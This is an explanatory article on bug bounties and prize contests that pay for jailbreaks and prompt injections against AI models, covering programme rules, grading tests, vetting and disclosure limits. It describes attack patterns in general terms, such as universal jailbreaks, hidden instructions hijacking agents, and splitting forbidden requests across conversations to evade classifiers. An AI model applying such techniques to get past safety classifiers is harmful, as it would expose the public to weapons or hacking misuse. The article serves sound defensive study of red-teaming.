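# Bug bounties and other rewards for finding harmful outputs from AI systems

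## What these programmes are and where they came from

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a qualifying flaw under published rules. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s, mostly for flaws that let an intruder steal data or take over a machine. More recently, some AI developers and independent organisations have begun to pay for adversarial outputs, which are harmful outputs or actions that someone has deliberately drawn from an AI system. A finding might be a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon, or a web page that makes an AI assistant act against the person using it. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward for biological findings to $50,000.

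### From software flaws to model behaviour

Suppose a customer of an online shop changes one digit in the web address of her order page and sees a stranger's name, address and purchases. If the shop runs a bounty, she has a reason to tell the shop first. She sends it the steps she took, and a member of staff repeats them, sees the same order and confirms the flaw. An engineer adds a check that the person asking for an order is the person who placed it, and the shop pays her. From then on, anyone who repeats the steps gets an error message.

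OpenAI's bounty for ordinary security flaws worked roughly this way from its first day in April 2023. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported 14 accepted flaws within 24 hours and an average payment of $1,287.50, though most payments were between $200 and $300. People who submitted flaws waited two hours on average to hear whether their report was valid.

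If someone reports that a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen when asked in a certain roundabout way, a member of staff who repeats the steps may still get a refusal, because a language model picks its words partly by chance. To confirm the report, the company has to run the attack many times and decide what success rate counts. Even an attack with a low success rate can be a concern, because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who makes twenty attempts has about an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰).

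A model's harmful behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so there is no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct. The developer can train the model further or put a filter in front of it. Either measure may block the reported wording but miss a paraphrase, and either may also block legitimate questions from biology students. OpenAI gives a similar reason for excluding such findings from its security bounty, saying that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

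Harmful outputs are also harder to identify than ordinary security flaws. A shop's website clearly has a flaw if it reveals a stranger's address, but whether three paragraphs about a virus are dangerous depends on how specific they are, whether they are correct and whether a library would have supplied the same information. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic makes this judgement at its sole discretion.

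### Terms

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop misuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, check who is asking for access, and monitor what users do. They also run safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, apply a written list of principles about which content to allow. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks.

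A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for one question or context and little beyond it, while a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of forbidden requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because a person trying to make a weapon has a long series of questions to ask, and would otherwise have to find a new jailbreak for each one.

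In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material read by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks such as browsing or sending email). Those instructions make the agent act against its user's interests.

Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. A company's own staff, contractors and bounty hunters all do it, so a bounty is one way of paying for red teaming.

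Misuse is the harm a person does by using an AI system as a tool. The pathogen example is misuse, and so is prompt injection, since a human attacker wrote the hidden instructions. Catastrophic misalignment can happen without an attacker, when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, with disastrous results.

### Four kinds of programme

Anthropic's current programme is a standing bounty, meaning that it has no closing date. It runs through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for others. Accepted applicants can submit jailbreaks at any time and get free access to a version of the newest model with its live classifiers. This suits a product that changes every few months, because participants can test each new model as it appears.

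A time-limited private challenge is narrower and usually tests something before release. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic invited experienced researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet released, running on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The challenge closed on 18 May 2025 after about a week, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, and Anthropic moved the participants into a new invite-only programme covering its next model. Companies also call these time-limited challenges bug bounties.

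In a public prize contest, entrants compete for prize money, often by attacking several companies' models at once. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run such contests on its Arena platform since September 2024. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the largest so far, which offers $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsor the contest, which adds new scenarios each week until 2 November 2026. Entrants work in simulated environments, so a hijacked agent does no real damage. They don't have to be engineers, and the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. However, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than attacking chatbots did.

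In the fourth kind of programme, a third party buys findings about other firms' models. Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* traces the idea to the security companies iDefense and TippingPoint, which began paying for flaws in almost any vendor's software in 2002 and 2005 respectively. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, opened its own version for AI models, 0DIN, in June 2024. It argued that a developer's own temporary bounty helps only that developer's models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* covers models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others. 0DIN cannot repair these models itself. After agreeing terms with the finder, it tries to contact the affected company, which can then ask for the full report.

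### How AI developers came to pay for jailbreaks

According to Mozilla, Netscape launched the first bug bounty in the mid-1990s, offering rewards for finding flaws in its Navigator browser. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) write in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that vendors and the outside researchers who probed their products had often treated each other as enemies. Bounties and the norm of "responsible disclosure" helped resolve this conflict by paying researchers and giving vendors time to fix a flaw before the public heard of it.

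In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) included the question of whether the same bargain could work for AI in a research agenda that grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. In an appendix entry on "AI-specific exploit bounties", they asked whether existing bounties would extend to AI, whether vendors should offer new ones, and whether governments, charities or philanthropists could pay where vendors would not, for example for open-source software with no company behind it. They had in mind the attacks of the time, such as doctored images that fool an image classifier or corrupted training data, and did not consider chatbots that give dangerous advice. In a neighbouring entry, they asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system, a difficulty these programmes have faced ever since. The report covered only deliberate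 misuse and left unintended harm to the separate literature on AI safety, a division that most reward programmes still follow.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties" in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a proposal with 59 authors. They argued that outsiders had too little incentive, and no formal process, for finding and reporting such problems, so journalists and civil society groups did much of the work, often without access to the systems. Safety here meant properties such as reliability in conditions unlike those in training.

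"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) doubted that software bounties would transfer neatly to AI. Developers would have to set prices for different severities, decide how to assess submissions, and avoid rewarding the wrong kind of effort, and there might be too few capable hunters to provide much assurance. The paper argued that a developer might sometimes pay for a finding it could not fix, because telling users accurately about a system's limits has value in itself. OpenAI's security bounty later rejected that position. In July 2021, Twitter tried a bias bounty on the algorithm that cropped users' images.

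OpenAI's bounty, announced on 11 April 2023, offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws and nothing for jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2023). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported the exclusion the same day. The rules, hosted by the bounty platform Bugcrowd, list "getting the model to say bad things to you" among the findings that earn no money, and direct such reports to a feedback form. OpenAI has since raised the top security reward to $172,000 (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). Google and Microsoft also opened AI bounties in 2023. Google's covered prompt injection and theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, according to the survey in *FLARE-AI* (2026).

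Anthropic was already paying a small group of invited researchers to find safety problems in its released models. In August 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, it offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak against a safeguard it had not yet deployed. The announcement focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on cybersecurity. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions. This left graders with less to judge, since they still had to decide what counted as an answer but not which harms mattered.

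OpenAI adopted a similar test for biology. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) opened for applications on 25 August 2025 and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical set. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) followed in April with five questions, and in July the company turned the series into a continuing private programme.

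The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March pays for a broader set of problems, especially prompt injections that make an agent leak data or take a harmful action, but it still excludes jailbreaks. Flaws outside the listed categories may earn a reward if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which is close to the company's reasoning in 2023. OpenAI therefore pays the general public mainly for problems that resemble software bugs, and pays selected researchers for jailbreaks in a field where it considers the possible harm grave enough. Anthropic widened its own list of such fields in July 2026, when it opened a separate bounty for jailbreaks that unlock its models' hacking abilities. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) covers this bounty.

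### From reward to less misuse

All of these programmes depend on the same sequence of events. A reward leads skilled people to search for ways past a system's safeguards. They find some that the developer had missed, and report them instead of using, selling or posting them. The developer then fixes the weaknesses, and people who want to misuse the system succeed less often.

Any step in this sequence can fail. The money may attract people who look only for the easiest finding that qualifies, or fail to attract the few who could find the worst ones. A finder may prefer publicity to a confidential payment. A repair may block one technique but miss a similar one, or block so many harmless requests that the developer withdraws it. A would-be attacker whom one company shuts out may switch to another company's model, or to one that anybody can download and run without a classifier. Counts of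 reports and payments can show that people searched and reported, but not whether misuse fell, because a bounty programme does not ordinarily observe what attackers do afterwards.

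## Deciding which outputs earn a reward

Entrants and companies can disagree about whether an output is dangerous, so organisers set a test that a report can pass or fail. When a flaw resembles a software bug, they mostly ask whether an attacker could use it to harm another user or the company. When the concern is dangerous knowledge, Anthropic and OpenAI use a fixed list of questions.

### The fixed-question test

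Anthropic used this design to test a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers on the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The company gave outside participants ten "forbidden" queries and let them use any jailbreaking technique. An attack counted as universal only if the model answered all ten queries in detail.

The organiser of such a test first picks a type of harm to test for. Anthropic has narrowed its choice over time. Its 2024 round covered hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but in May 2025 it asked only about those weapons. Under its current rules, dated March 2026, it pays only for jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

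Next, the organiser writes ten questions and shows them only to accepted participants, because a public list would reveal to potential attackers which knowledge the developer considers most dangerous. The developer could still tune its safeguards to the list, however. The model might then refuse those ten questions but answer another on the same subject, and the bounty would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

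The entrant then has to find one technique that works for every question. OpenAI asks for a single prompt, while Anthropic asks for a "generalized technique", which presumably lets an entrant adapt the wording to each question. In its GPT-5 round, OpenAI also offered a smaller prize to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts, but it listed no such prize for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also requires each attempt to start in a new chat, so the entrant cannot use earlier messages to prepare the model. This makes the result easier to repeat, because a grader can paste in the same prompt. The attempt must not trigger moderation either, so the entrant has to get past the filters around the model as well as the model's training to refuse.

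Entrants attack the whole system at once, so they can miss a weak layer behind a strong one. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, describes such a weakness in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With its biological classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests from a test on evading screening. Variants with the full safeguards refused every time, so a bounty hunter attacking the finished product would have seen only refusals. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

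Anthropic grades answers with an internal rubric for detail and accuracy, and pays on a sliding scale. Accuracy matters because a language model can write confident laboratory instructions that would not work, and a grader without training in biology might count them as a success. OpenAI asks only that the prompt "successfully answer" the questions, and its calls for applicants do not explain how it judges success.

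### The biology and hacking bounties today

OpenAI's series began in July 2025 with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered only ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. That round and the GPT-5 round that followed each had ten questions. For the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI cut the number to five and limited the test to the model inside Codex Desktop, its coding application.

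Other things being equal, a shorter list of questions makes a universal jailbreak easier to find. Suppose a prompt gets a good answer to any one question 80% of the time, and the questions are independent. It will get good answers to all ten questions about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and to all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). In its call for applicants, OpenAI did not explain the change, and the five questions may be harder than the ten were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT-5.5 test is harder or easier to beat than the GPT-5 one.

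When OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026, it kept GPT-5.5 in scope until 27 July and named GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope after that. It has not publicly named a newer model for this bounty, although it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The July announcement described the programme as covering frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", so the newer ones are probably in scope by now. But OpenAI said it would communicate later changes to its researchers, so an outsider cannot confirm this. Anthropic avoids this uncertainty because its participants always test its newest model.

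For its hacking bounty, which it opened with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of harms where the biology bounty has a list of questions. Its classifiers sort requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, which Anthropic intends to block in every case.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or breaking into a system to test its defences. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic expects to block it until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.
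- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging or repairing a known flaw, where any block is probably a false positive.

Getting the model to write ransomware defeats the purpose of the cyber classifiers, whereas getting past a block on debugging shows very little. The classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, cheating in games, or tricks that reveal the model's standing instructions.

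Anthropic also asks how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, and how many kinds of task it works on. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same output today would add nothing. A developer that uses a fixed list of biology questions instead has to rewrite it as public knowledge and rival models advance.

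### Bounties for agents and data

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty rewards a prompt injection only if the finder shows that the hidden text hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time. The company also accepts cases where its agents perform a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, where a model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning, or where a user gets around a ban. For other harmful actions by an agent, the finder has to show "plausible and material harm". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that the top reward requires a consistently reproducible problem and clear recommended remedies.

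Google draws a similar boundary. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, it pays for attacks that make its AI take a harmful action or leak a user's private data, that change how another person's assistant behaves (for instance, through a calendar invitation), or that steal a model's parameters. It does not pay for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or for getting a model to produce content that breaks its policies.

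In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven developers on whether they ran bounties for universal jailbreaks. Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data from a model. The institute listed no programme at xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. These entries are more than a year old, and any of the companies may have changed its rules since. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reported that Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems. One type of flaw in the table is an input that reliably makes a model produce a highly unexpected output.

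### Why most vendors exclude jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues studied how the AI industry as a whole treats such reports. They took 264 companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through search engines and in the standard file where websites post security contacts. They found 168 policies, and 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers separately labelled a sample of 100 passages to check that they agreed, and the team then compared archived versions of the policies up to August 2025.

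Of the 264 companies, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, 40% ran a bounty of some kind, and only 18% mentioned AI problems. The table shows how many times Piao and colleagues found a policy placing each type of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying or stealing a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
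| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These counts understate what companies accept. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy never mentions AI. The researchers also could not measure private programmes, which is where OpenAI pays for biology jailbreaks. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, but the programme's May 2026 policy directs people who find one to a separate email address, and Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats.

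Eight vendors said they excluded such reports because they showed too little impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the results could not be reproduced. OpenAI's reason, which dates back to 2023, is that there is no single bug to fix. OpenAI also refuses to pay for information that anyone can easily find with a search engine. Google said that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", which implies that there would always be new ones to report. It also argued that a jailbreak affects only the attacker's own session.

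Google's argument about sessions makes sense for a security team whose job is to protect users from one another. It doesn't work for biological weapons, because the people at risk are outside the session and may never have used the product. OpenAI's point about search engines is sound for many reports, but not for questions whose detailed answers are hard to find, and a developer can choose questions of that kind.

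The objections about repair and supply are stronger. The fixed-question test partly addresses them by limiting which reports the company has to pay for. Anthropic pays for novel techniques that work across a whole field, so it can reject variations on known ones. A report can also be useful even if the flaw can't be cleanly fixed, because Anthropic wants the programme to measure how well its safeguards and monitoring work. Neither point would help much with a general bounty on offensive or false output, where there are far more cases and less agreement about the harm.

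Such output nonetheless accounts for a large share of public complaints. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents involving the companies they studied, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports of these problems. Press coverage shapes the incident database they used, so the 41% may partly reflect what journalists find newsworthy. They recommended that vendors track these problems through separate reporting channels and did not argue for including them in bounties.

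### Three borderline reports

A prompt injection that works one time in ten falls well short of OpenAI's 50% threshold. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that this threshold is far too high because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. The example doesn't quite fit, since the Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks at any success rate and the 50% rule applies to hijacked agents. But similar reasoning applies to agents. If 1,000 agents read a web page with hidden instructions that work 10% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them. The essay also quotes more flexible wording from OpenAI's detailed rules, under which the company accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the finder can show that the result was not a fluke. OpenAI may therefore pay for some attacks below 50%, though a finder can't count on it.

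Developers have a practical reason to prefer reliable attacks, which take fewer attempts to confirm. If an attack works half the time, a staff member who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works one time in ten, the same chance takes 34 attempts. After a repair, the developer needs about as many failures in a row before it can believe that the repair worked. This is a burden when many reports of unreliable attacks arrive, but a script can run the attempts. The burden seems a better argument for requiring finders to submit a record of repeated trials than for setting a minimum success rate of 50%.

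The biology test has no published minimum success rate, but requiring one prompt to answer every question effectively sets one. A prompt with an independent one-in-ten chance on each of five questions will answer all five in a single pass about once in 100,000 passes. A real attacker could retry each question separately and would need about 50 attempts on average to get all five answers. The test could therefore reject a jailbreak that would work for a patient attacker unless the developer detected the 45 or so failures and cut off the account.

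A prompt might answer only four of five questions. OpenAI would not count it as a universal jailbreak but might pay a smaller award for a "partial win" at its discretion. Anthropic's published definition doesn't specify how many questions a technique may miss, but the company has paid for a borderline case. One of the four winning teams in its February 2025 public challenge passed all eight levels with a jailbreak judged "borderline-universal", according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. How much the missing answer matters depends on how the questions relate to one another, which a count of correct answers doesn't show. If the questions cover five separate routes to a weapon, an attacker with four answers still has four routes. If they are five steps on one route, the missing step might stop the attacker, or the attacker might find it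 in a textbook.

In the third case, an attacker splits a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless, then combines the answers. If the parts are spread over several conversations, the attack fails OpenAI's biology test because the company requires a single prompt in one clean chat. Anthropic might accept it in the biology bounty if the same way of splitting worked for every question and the combined answers were detailed enough. Anthropic's hacking bounty is less favourable to such a report because many of the parts would be low-risk or benign tasks that the company is willing to allow. It also lowers its estimate of the capability gain when the attacker needs expert judgement to pick out the useful output.

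Developers treat split requests as a real danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and widened the range of information its monitoring uses for high-risk users. Those measures concern hacking. If OpenAI has similar ones for biology, a contest that requires a single prompt in a clean chat gives entrants no reason to test them.

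## Who may take part and what they may disclose

Anyone who wants to test whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen has to ask it to do so. The developer's monitoring may not distinguish the test from a real attempt, and the developer may close the tester's account. If the test succeeds, the tester has the dangerous answer and a method for getting more. Developers that pay for such findings therefore choose who may search for them and restrict what those people may say afterwards.

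### Testers who lose their accounts

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research done without such an arrangement. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, but described a case in which an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, gave no refunds, and blocked the credit cards and email addresses needed to open new accounts.

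A ban can also end a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues reported that some researchers avoided the more dangerous topics or showed their results only to close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and attack on their own machines. These observations come from informal conversations among people who had decided to do the research anyway, so they don't show how many others decided against it.

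Companies could also sue. US law allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and over breaking technical protections on copyrighted works, under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It is unclear how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to attacks on AI models. Longpre and colleagues take their legal examples from ordinary security research and from OpenAI's copyright dispute with the *New York Times*, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's probing of its model was hacking. Someone testing jailbreaks seems more likely to be banned than sued.

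### Applications and test accounts

A bounty can avoid both dangers by giving permission in advance. Anthropic takes applications to its biology programme through an online form and reviews them as they arrive. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement, receive an invitation through HackerOne, and open a developer account with an email address that HackerOne issues. They may use the free test model only for authorised red teaming. The HackerOne address and the separate model name presumably help Anthropic distinguish testers' questions about pathogens from those of other users.

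OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of biology red-teamers to its GPT-5.5 round and also considered new applicants. SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety and security teams review submissions to the public Safety Bug Bounty and can pass them to each other. Vetting matters less for the public program because a tester can demonstrate a hijacked agent on their own account without learning anything about weapons.

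Vetting may exclude some of the best attackers. The top performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer, who might have looked unpromising on an application that asked for experience in biology or security. Anthropic's programme rules don't state how it selects people. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Applicants without such contacts sometimes got no reply. Those programmes were not bounties, but a bounty with private selection could have the same problem.

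### What a participant may say

Under Anthropic's rules, participants may tell the public that the programme exists and that Anthropic selected them to take part. Without express permission, they may not disclose:

- any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed
- the test questions
- details of the classifiers and other safeguards
- information about the models they tested
- the identity of other participants
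- anything else related to the programme.

Suppose a participant submits a technique that gets an answer to every test question, and Anthropic rejects it as too similar to an earlier one. She can say that she takes part, but not that she submitted a jailbreak or that Anthropic rejected it, because the last item on the list covers both. She also can't show the answers to an independent biologist and ask whether they are dangerous. If the technique still works six months later, she needs Anthropic's permission to warn anyone else.

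Anthropic has much more freedom with a participant's work than she does. It may use, store, share or publish everything she submits, indefinitely and with no further obligation to her.

OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications. Participants therefore can't publish, for example, a message from OpenAI explaining why it refused to pay them.

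### Which secrets are worth keeping

The case for secrecy is strongest for the jailbreak itself. Anyone with an account could use a working biology jailbreak as soon as it became public, and the developer might not be able to block it quickly. Information about the classifiers could also help an attacker get around them.

The rule about fixed jailbreaks is harder to judge. Software researchers often publish a flaw once the vendor has repaired it. But publishing a jailbreak that Anthropic has blocked could help attackers find a variant that the repair missed, and the original may still work on another company's model. *FLARE-AI*, which surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, notes that universal flaws can affect many systems at once.

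That is also a good reason to tell the competitor, but a participant needs permission to do so. Developers could tell each other, but the survey found little evidence that they share reports with competitors. Secrecy can therefore hide a jailbreak from both attackers and other developers that need to block it.

Developers have less reason to conceal how the programme operates. A developer could publish how many reports it received, how many it paid for, why it rejected the rest and how long repairs took, without describing any techniques. If outsiders know only that a developer paid for two jailbreaks, they can't tell whether its safeguards were strong, few people tried, or the grading was strict.

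Secrecy without an end date also removes some of the pressure on companies to fix flaws. In software security, a researcher usually keeps a flaw confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days, so the vendor knows that publication is coming. *FLARE-AI* cites earlier research in which disclosure by outsiders made companies fix flaws much faster. Anthropic's published rules set no date after which participants may speak.

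AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* criticises the current arrangements, drawing on its contributors' experience of reporting jailbreaks. They had to approach people they knew at AI companies to get their findings noticed, which most researchers can't do. They also note that Anthropic keeps its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons tightly restricted, but runs an open channel for hacking jailbreaks that is friendlier to disclosure. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the hacking channel after the US government reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over its hacking abilities.

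The timing fits that explanation, but the two subjects also differ in how much disclosure helps people protect themselves. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in software, the software's owner can use the finding to repair it. Publishing a method for making a pathogen does not give the public a comparable way to protect itself. AI Frontiers describes the hacking channel as uncompensated, although El lado del mal called it a bug bounty. If AI Frontiers is right, people who report through it get more freedom to publish but no money.

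Outsiders could check a developer's decisions without making jailbreaks public. *FLARE-AI* describes a red-teaming event at DEF CON 32, a security conference, where participants submitted reports with statistical evidence and an independent panel settled disputes. A biology bounty could use a similar panel, whose members would sign the same non-disclosure agreement as the participants. The panel could publish how often it overturned the developer's decisions.

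### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith. Several AI developers already offered one in March 2024, when Longpre and colleagues reviewed their policies. Most of these promises covered ordinary security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account, while the companies' usage policies prohibited jailbreaks. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher who embarrassed either company would have had to rely on that company's judgement.

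Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments covering research into any output that their usage policies forbid. Under the legal commitment, a developer would promise not to sue under the two American laws and would waive any terms of service that prohibited the research. Under the technical commitment, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, let them appeal against account suspensions, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would stay within the permitted systems, respect other people's privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period.

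A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what the person did, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. Someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This is a good answer for the legal promise, because the developer could still sue anyone who had acted in bad faith.

Reviewing research afterwards works less well for accounts, because a user who asks about pathogens may have the information long before any review if the developer leaves the account open. Longpre and colleagues accept that some exemptions from account suspension may need review in advance, and suggest that universities, government bodies or non-profits do it. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse by its researchers, and would have its own access keys so that the developer could trace its use. The University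 of Michigan already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

For biology, advance review by an outside organisation seems the better option. Testers are still vetted, but someone other than the company under test chooses them. Developers could still undermine this by agreeing to work only with uncritical partners, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge.

Some of the proposed protection already exists. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the wording ambiguous. A company's promise can't prevent a prosecution, but the US Department of Justice adopted a policy in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged". Its definition refers to security flaws, however, and may not cover a chatbot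 that gives dangerous advice. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

*FLARE-AI* reports that the US Copyright Office allows limited exemptions for research on protected systems, and that OECD and European Union initiatives promote immunity for researchers who follow an authorised disclosure process. The paper still treats researchers' liability as unresolved in 2026. Accepted bounty participants probably face less legal risk than independent researchers because the developer has authorised their tests.

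### One report for several companies

Safe harbour would protect people who report flaws, but they also need to know where to send their reports. *FLARE-AI* found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Of the 12 systems in its survey, only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Someone whose jailbreak worked on four companies' models might have to find and complete four different forms.

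The team behind the survey built an open-source reporting system, also called FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces its origins to a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI. The system works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
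2. If the report involves such material, the form blocks the submission and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
3. For other reports, the form shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
4. The reporter downloads the finished report or chooses who should receive it. The possible recipients include AI developers, incident databases and bodies that coordinate the repair of software flaws.

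FLARE-AI's design lets developers receive full technical details while incident databases receive only public information. It doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for someone looking for unfixed flaws.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. In some sessions, security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had found. They ran into ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, so the team changed the form. These sessions tested whether people could use the form, but the team has not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) described the launch version as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

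The system offers little to participants in the biology bounties, because their agreements bar them from sending findings to other developers without permission. It could help an independent researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several models. The researcher would still need to choose recipients carefully, because each additional one makes a leak of the method more likely.

### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

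Many people bypass reporting channels and post their jailbreaks on social media. One of the best-known is a pseudonymous researcher called Pliny the Liberator. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported Pliny's claim to have "liberated" Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, a claim Anthropic disputed. In July, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak outside any bounty program but withheld the method, reportedly because Pliny feared that releasing it would lead to more bans on models.

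That fear had a recent basis. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. If a report can lead a government to restrict a model, a finder who wants to keep using it has a reason to stay silent.

Pliny's announcement warned the public, which a participant in Anthropic's bounty would have needed permission to do. Withholding the method kept it from attackers, but without a method, outsiders cannot check such a claim and a developer has nothing specific to repair.

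A trusted intermediary could solve both problems. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, already has links to FLARE-AI. Such a body could test a jailbreak privately, send the method to every affected developer, and tell the public only that it worked.

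## How payment shapes the search

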